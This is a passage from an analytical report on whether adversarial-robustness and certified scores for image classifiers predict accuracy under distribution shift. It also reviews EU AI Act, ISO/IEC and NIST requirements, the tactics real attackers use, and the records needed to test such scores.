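Suppose that models with 80 percent ordinary accuracy typically get 69 percent on the new images, and models with 90 percent typically get 80. Model A has 80 percent ordinary accuracy and gets 75 percent on the new images, which is 6 points above the typical result, so its effective robustness is 6 points. Model B has 90 percent ordinary accuracy and gets 76 percent, so its effective robustness is −4 points. B is still one point more accurate than A on the new images.

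Ordinary accuracy predicted the standard models' accuracy on shifted data very well. It explained practically all of the variation between them on ImageNetV2, 95 percent on ObjectNet (photographs of objects in varied scenes), and 95 and 83 percent on two sets of video frames.

Among the non-standard models, effective robustness against projected gradient descent attacks was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.05). For the average over many image corruptions, the correlation was 0.24, which corresponds to about 6 percent of the variation. Training on much more data was the only method that improved results on several natural shifts, and it did not always work. One model trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than the line predicted.

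Video was a partial exception. Taori and colleagues scored each model on the frame it handled worst among neighbouring frames that look nearly identical to a person. Adversarially trained models scored above the line by 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. But adversarial training also lowered their ordinary accuracy. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common architecture, were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on these frames, respectively, than the version trained without it.

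Adversarial training had a clearer benefit on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. One adversarially trained model scored 22.7 points above the line and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. The benefit can therefore depend on the kind of shift.

Higher accuracy on ordinary data doesn't always go with higher accuracy on shifted data either. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that in some datasets, models that do better on ordinary (in-distribution, or ID) data tend to do worse on shifted (out-of-distribution, or OOD) data. A buyer with labelled data from the intended setting should test models on it directly.

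### Seven hundred models under attack and shift

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023; not the GREAT Score team) tested whether models keep their accuracy under attack when the data shift. It covered 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained, and attacked them on ordinary, corrupted and naturally shifted images. RobustBench's earlier analysis had used 39 models and three shifts, according to the OODRobustBench website. To make so many tests practical, the study used an attack that was about 32 times faster than AutoAttack and gave accuracies within 0.16 points of AutoAttack's on average.

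Models' accuracy under attack on ordinary images predicted their accuracy under attack on shifted images very well. For most shifts, a straight line explained more than 90 percent of the variation between models. The fit was looser for noise, fog, low contrast and a few natural shifts, and it got worse when Li and colleagues removed the weaker models. A leaderboard is therefore least reliable for choosing between the strong models a buyer would consider.

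Under these shifts, average accuracy against attacks in the largest-coordinate norm fell by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 points on ImageNet. One CIFAR-10 model lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Three other versions of the same method did not have this problem, so the cause is probably how that one model was trained.

Improvements on ordinary images also carried over only partly to shifted ones. On ImageNet, 10 more points of attacked accuracy on clear images came with only about 1 more point in fog. Extending the trend lines, Li and colleagues estimate that a model with perfect attacked accuracy on ordinary images would reach 66 percent under shift on CIFAR-10 and 43 percent on ImageNet. That is a long extrapolation, since the best CIFAR-10 model in their results reached about 71 percent on ordinary images.

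These results concern inputs that are both shifted and attacked. Li and colleagues compared accuracy on shifted but unattacked images with accuracy under attack, and saw no evident correlation on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet. They attribute this partly to the models they trained themselves, many of which were accurate but easy to attack.

Their published results for 20 leading or well-known models on each data set make it possible to separate the two influences. The table gives rank correlations with plain accuracy on shifted images, calculated from those results. The last row gives the correlation for attacked accuracy after controlling for ordinary accuracy.

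| Predictor, measured on ordinary images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Attacked accuracy | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attacked accuracy, at equal ordinary accuracy | 0.04 | 0.47 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack score predicts accuracy on corrupted and shifted data only because the models that resist attacks best also have the highest ordinary accuracy, so it adds no information once ordinary accuracy is known. On ImageNet, the score does seem to add some information. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.47 or further from zero would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time, so this result is suggestive at best. It also covers only adversarially trained models near the top of the ranking.

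Attacked accuracy can be very misleading for models built to handle corrupted images. CARD-Deck, which led RobustBench's ranking for common corruptions, got 83.5 percent of shifted CIFAR-10 images right, more than any of the 20 models in the calculation above. Its attacked accuracy on ordinary images was 1 percent. The best of the 20 on shifted images got 79.0 percent right and had an attacked accuracy of 69.5 percent. A buyer choosing between the two by attacked accuracy would reject CARD-Deck, which would be a mistake if the concern were weather and blur but correct if it were attackers.

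### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Accuracy* revisits the question with 326 ImageNet models. In matched comparisons, adversarial training improved robustness to new domains, which seems to contradict the older results. The results differ partly because the study measures robustness as accuracy on shifted images divided by ordinary accuracy. A model that drops from 60 to 33 percent therefore scores higher (0.55) than one that drops from 80 to 40 percent (0.50), even though the second model classifies more of the shifted images correctly.

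The results also depend on the test images. *Beyond Accuracy* uses renditions, sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes and photographs with altered textures. Adversarial training makes models rely more on shape and less on texture, which probably helps with images like these. Taori and colleagues' result on ImageNet-R is consistent with this. Neither result implies a benefit for ordinary photographs from a new camera.

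The study also found that training on a larger data set improved nearly every quality it measured, including robustness to corruption, but made transformers less robust to attacks.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100,000 models from 26 training methods on shifts without attacks. Simple alterations of the training images worked best overall, and models usually did worse under two shifts at once than under one. A method that helped with one shift tended to help with others, which helps explain why one test can sometimes substitute for another. This supports testing on a shift that resembles the intended use, even if it isn't an exact match. But *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model's lead at one severity can disappear when the same shift gets only slightly stronger.

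Two more papers give reasons not to substitute attacks for shifts when testing a model. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that features destroyed by tiny, deliberate changes may still survive blur or a change of contrast. A medical classifier that depends on such features could therefore fail every attack and still work on scans from another hospital. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) cites earlier findings that adversarial training can make models worse under shift, but identifies counterexamples when the attacks used in training are small. Whether adversarial training helps or hurts under shift seems to depend on how the developer trained the model.

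### Certified scores, CLEVER and the CERScore

Most of this evidence comes from attacked accuracy and applies only partly to certified scores. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the order of certified radii is mostly the same on corrupted images as on ordinary ones, at least among smoothed classifiers at one noise level. None of the studies here measures how well certified scores predict plain accuracy under shift across a large set of models. Certified scores would probably predict it less well than attacked accuracy does, because they also depend on how easily a verifier can handle the network.

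Nobody seems to have tested whether CLEVER or the CERScore predicts later performance on corrupted or shifted data. The indirect evidence for CLEVER is discouraging. In Su and colleagues' comparison, more accurate ImageNet models tended to have lower CLEVER scores, though scaling may explain part of this. Taori and colleagues found that more accurate models do better on natural shifts. If both patterns hold for the same models, models with higher CLEVER scores would tend to be less accurate on new photographs.

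The amount of computation required may be one reason the test is missing. Computing CLEVER scores for Taori and colleagues' 204 models on 100 images each would take about 10 billion gradients, even with only one rival class per image. CERScores have been published for only three ImageNet models, far too few to separate the score's predictive value from that of ordinary accuracy.

### Certificates for the shift itself

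A tester can try to certify accuracy under shift directly, rather than rely on a score for small changes. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) do this in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*. They measure shift by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. If half of the images move by 1 and the rest don't move, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.5.

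The method randomly alters each input once before the model sees it. Suppose the alterations follow a normal distribution with spread σ, and the data shift by a Wasserstein distance of at most ε. The theorem then guarantees:

accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before the shift − erf(ε / (2√2 · σ))

Both accuracies are for the model with random alterations. The error function, erf, is a standard curve that rises from 0 towards 1. As in ordinary smoothing, the proof relies on the overlap between an input's randomly altered versions before and after it moves. For a model with 90 percent accuracy before the shift, the formula gives:

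| Shift divided by σ | Largest loss in points | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 86.0% |
| 0.25 | 9.9 | 80.1% |
| 0.5 | 19.7 | 70.3% |
| 1 | 38.3 | 51.7% |
| 2 | 68.3 | 21.7% |

The distance can measure things other than changes in pixel values. For a colour shift, Kumar and colleagues give red, green and blue a setting each, multiply each colour's values by 2 raised to the power of its setting, then rescale the image. The size of the change is the length of the vector formed by the three settings. Doubling the red values before rescaling counts as 1, although it may alter every pixel. If a new camera did this to half of all images and σ were 1, the model would lose at most 19.7 percentage points of accuracy. They also certify changes in hue, brightness and colour saturation.

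In CIFAR-10 tests, the method's guaranteed accuracy under small shifts was often higher than the measured accuracy of an undefended model. The method uses one altered copy per prediction, while ordinary smoothing needs thousands. It also avoids the Lipschitz constant that some earlier bounds required, which is extremely large for deep networks. Other earlier bounds used measures of difference that reach their maximum or become infinite when two distributions share no inputs, even if every image has changed only slightly.

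Still, the guarantee excludes many shifts that matter in practice. Under the colour distance, a blurred photograph is infinitely far from the original, because no change of colour settings turns one into the other. A change in the mix of classes also puts the new data infinitely far from the original data, because examples with different labels are infinitely far apart. If a disease becomes twice as common among a hospital's patients, the certificate no longer applies, even if the scans of healthy and sick people look the same as before.

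For shifts that pixel distances cover, the guarantee quickly becomes too weak to be useful as the shift grows. If every image changed by a distance of 6.3, like the one with the shifted white line in the previous section, and σ were 1, the formula would allow accuracy to fall by more than 99 points. A larger σ would strengthen the guarantee but usually lower the accuracy from which the loss is subtracted. The user also has to know or assume the size of the shift, because it can't be learned from the certificate.

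The guarantee is little help in choosing between models. At a given σ, the formula subtracts the same loss from every model's accuracy, so the guarantees always rank models by their accuracy before the shift. If one model has 90 percent accuracy with random alterations and another has 88 percent, the first gets the better guarantee at every distance, even if only the first fails completely in the new conditions the buyer has in mind.

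## Scores in audits, standards and deployed systems

No EU law or major international standard sets a minimum robustness score or specifies which score to use, although several documents allow certificates as evidence. Companies publish little about the scores they calculate, and documented attacks rarely resemble the tiny input changes against which the scores measure robustness.

### What the EU AI Act requires

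Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". High-risk systems include credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The article, reproduced on the Commission's *Article 15* page, gives no number or robustness metric and leaves it to the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

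The article deals with robustness and adversarial examples in separate paragraphs. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and a provider can achieve it with a backup system. Adversarial examples come under cybersecurity, where providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. A provider could use a certificate, a limit on queries or a human check of unusual inputs to help show that it has done this. A model with a certified accuracy of zero could therefore comply. A high certified accuracy doesn't guarantee compliance either, because the provider could still lack a plan for a faulty sensor.

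Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to declare their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the level of robustness the provider tested, but again the law specifies no metric. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on both robustness and cybersecurity.

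Article 15 does not apply yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a bank could launch a loan model in November 2027 and keep using it unchanged without having to meet Article 15. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if they are unchanged. Aviation regulators must take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write rules for safety components.

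Providers can't yet rely on a harmonised standard for robustness either. A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in several areas, including robustness. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only a standard on quality management had come out, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

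The robustness standard is at an early stage. The project page for *AI trustworthiness framework* at DIN, the German standards body, lists a start date of 4 August 2026 and the planned number EN 18229-5. Article 15 places adversarial examples under cybersecurity, and the draft standard on that subject, CEN's *prEN 18282*, is further along. It went out for comment in May 2026.

### Spain's interim guide

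AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, has published a non-binding guide for providers who don't want to wait for the standards. The agency expects the robustness standard to be Part 2 of the EN 18229 series, but in CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 2 is now a standard on transparency.

The guide recommends formal methods as one way to test a model, including exact solvers and CROWN, a linear relaxation method. A provider could therefore include a certificate in its documentation. But the robustness metrics the guide lists, such as the F1 score, Cohen's kappa and cross-validation results, measure how well predictions match the correct answers, not how far an input must change before the prediction changes.

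One of its two running examples is a system that detects false reports. To test it, the provider randomly changes 5 percent of the words in each report and checks whether the classification stays the same. This shows how sensitive the system is to accidental changes in wording, but someone trying to get a false report past it would choose the words deliberately. Suppose that replacing one key word in a 200-word report with a particular synonym changes the classification. The random test would replace that word in only one copy in 20, and even then would rarely pick that synonym.

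The guide also has a section on certifying robustness, but it uses "certifying" in a different sense. The mechanisms it suggests include two licences, the Hippocratic License and RAIL, which restrict how people may use software but do not prove anything about a model's predictions.

### International standards and NIST

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods "to prove robustness properties". An assessment under Part 2 can therefore use the kind of certificates that verifiers produce, but the standard doesn't set a passing score.

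Part 3 covers statistical methods. The draft from ISO/IEC (2025) was not yet a final standard in mid-2026, when the ISO/IEC page listed voting as closed. It describes five approaches:

| Approach | What the tester measures | Similar score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Loss of accuracy under changed conditions | Accuracy on shifted data |
| Targeted test | Share of altered inputs that fail | Attacked accuracy |
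| Separability | Estimated lower bound on the minimal adversarial distance | CLEVER |
| Reliability engineering | Probability that the model violates a robustness property | Estimates from random changes |
| Curvature | How simple the shape of the model's output is | None in common use |

In most of these approaches, the organisation sets its own threshold in advance and justifies it. Two companies can therefore follow the same standard and hold their models to very different thresholds. Like the ratio in *Beyond Accuracy*, the first approach can favour a less accurate model because it measures only how much accuracy falls.

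The third approach estimates a Lipschitz constant with extreme value theory, as CLEVER does, although the draft cites a later method called SMART. ISO/IEC recommend using such estimates to compare models, "not in isolation as an absolute assessment of the robustness". The warning is sound, because an estimated bound guarantees nothing. But using the estimates to compare models is also doubtful. When Weng and colleagues compared their network with capped units to the uncapped one, CLEVER overrated the capped network.

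The draft also suggests that lower entropy, which means more confident predictions, is a sign of robustness. But a model's confidence depends partly on how its outputs are scaled, and GREAT Score has the same weakness.

For adversarial robustness, the draft recommends the error rate under input changes up to a fixed size, which is 100 percent minus attacked accuracy. Its suggested attacks include the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and is much weaker than AutoAttack. A company could therefore follow the draft and still report an error rate far below what a stronger attack would produce.

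In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an updated taxonomy of adversarial machine learning as voluntary guidance. NIST describes randomized smoothing, formal verification and adversarial training as the main defences against altered inputs. It also warns that formal verification takes a lot of computation, scales badly and supports only some kinds of operation. Like the European and international documents, the taxonomy does not require a certified score or set a minimum.

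### Toolkits and documented uses

IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free Python library, includes CLEVER and randomized smoothing alongside many attacks. The user chooses how many points CLEVER samples and how far from the input they may lie, so two auditors who choose different settings can get different scores for the same model. The toolbox makes scores easy to obtain, but this doesn't show that any company bases decisions on them.

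In one of the better-documented cases, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint study of formal methods for machine learning in 2023. They applied verification tools to a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical part will last. The study explored how proofs from such tools could support approval, so it isn't evidence that certified scores already determine which aviation systems are approved.

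Documented uses in medical devices, lending and public procurement are harder to find. Cortex Certifai sold a robustness score to companies, and researchers applied GREAT Score to six commercial face services, but neither case produced a public comparison of scores with later failures. Some companies may well use scores in unpublished internal audits. A buyer who receives a certified score has little help interpreting it because, according to Cullen and colleagues, practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes.

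### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to the defences that researchers study. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients to craft an input. One of their case studies looked at phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector with tricks such as blurred or cropped company logos.

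*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders normally can't see the model's gradients, and the systems aren't built to answer their queries, so the most practical attacks are changes made without any knowledge of the model. The paper isn't a neutral source for this conclusion, because it argues that resource-intensive defences aren't worthwhile in this field.

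*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks reported as real, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. Some would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. Academics carried out others without malice, sometimes against systems in actual use, so it is unclear who else would attempt them. A count of published cases can therefore exaggerate the threat.

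This evidence is mostly about how attackers find a change, while a robustness score depends on how large the change must be. Attackers can also find small changes by trial and error, as Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack does, so a lack of gradients doesn't make the scores irrelevant.

The size of the changes is a more serious problem. If blanking out a 50-by-50-pixel colour logo changes each of its colour values by 0.5, the change has a Euclidean length of about 43, while the largest radii in the smoothing results are around 3. A phisher can alter the whole page and has no reason to stay within that limit.

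For network traffic, a score can also be too pessimistic. Adding packets to a connection raises the number of bytes and often the duration, so an attacker can't change one feature alone. The nearest input that fools the model may therefore describe traffic that nobody could send. The nearest real attack is then further away than the score suggests, although an attacker who can send thousands of extra packets may still reach it easily.

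Incident records can miss attacks that rely on tiny changes, because those changes are meant to go unnoticed, whereas a blurred logo is easy to recognise afterwards. If investigators examined 100 randomly chosen successful attacks and found none that used gradients, the true share could still be as high as 3 percent at 95 percent confidence, and published cases are not a random sample. Attackers also have little reason to use a difficult method while an easy one works, so if developers block the simple tricks, the next attacks may look more like those in the research papers.

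### Records that would test a score

Few organisations publish a robustness score beside the failures that came later, so nobody knows how well the scores predict failures in use. Testing this would take four kinds of record for each model:

1. Before release, the developer records the score, the ordinary accuracy and everything needed to repeat the test: the model version, norm, size of change, attack or verifier, time limit and number format.
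2. In use, the operator logs the inputs, the predictions and the total number of requests.
3. Reviewers find the correct answer for a random sample of requests, and for every reported failure.
4. Reviewers who haven't seen the score classify each failure as an attack, an effect of changed conditions or an ordinary mistake.

The total number of requests matters because a popular model receives more complaints. A model with 40 failures in a million requests has a far lower failure rate than one with 10 failures in 10,000. A random sample of predictions matters because successful attacks often go unreported. Reviewers would need to check about 2,300 predictions from each model to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent.

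The test would also need about 30 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of −0.5 between scores and failure rates, or about 85 models if the correlation were −0.3. It would have to control for ordinary accuracy too, since a more accurate classifier may fail less often regardless of its robustness.

A company with two candidate models could run both on the same requests but use only one model's answers. This compares the models fairly on changes in the inputs, such as fog or a new camera, but not on attacks. Attackers adapt to the model whose answers are used, so the other model would look safer than it is.

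Cullen and colleagues suggest that certificates might roughly rank inputs by risk, but regard the absence of a certificate as the only reliable signal. Even with only one model, an operator could test both ideas by computing the certified radius of each sampled input and checking whether errors are more common among inputs with small radii or no certificate.

Some standards and guidance for such records are being developed. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) is a draft standard on logging. In its guidance on systems that continue to learn, AESIA asks providers to keep a public database of lessons from failures. Under the ISO/IEC draft, operators would regularly collect representative data and retest the model against its original thresholds. The draft also recommends a final assessment of a model's whole life when it is retired, to help the designers of its successor. If companies published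 those assessments with the original scores and failure counts, outsiders could check whether the higher-scoring models had failed less often.
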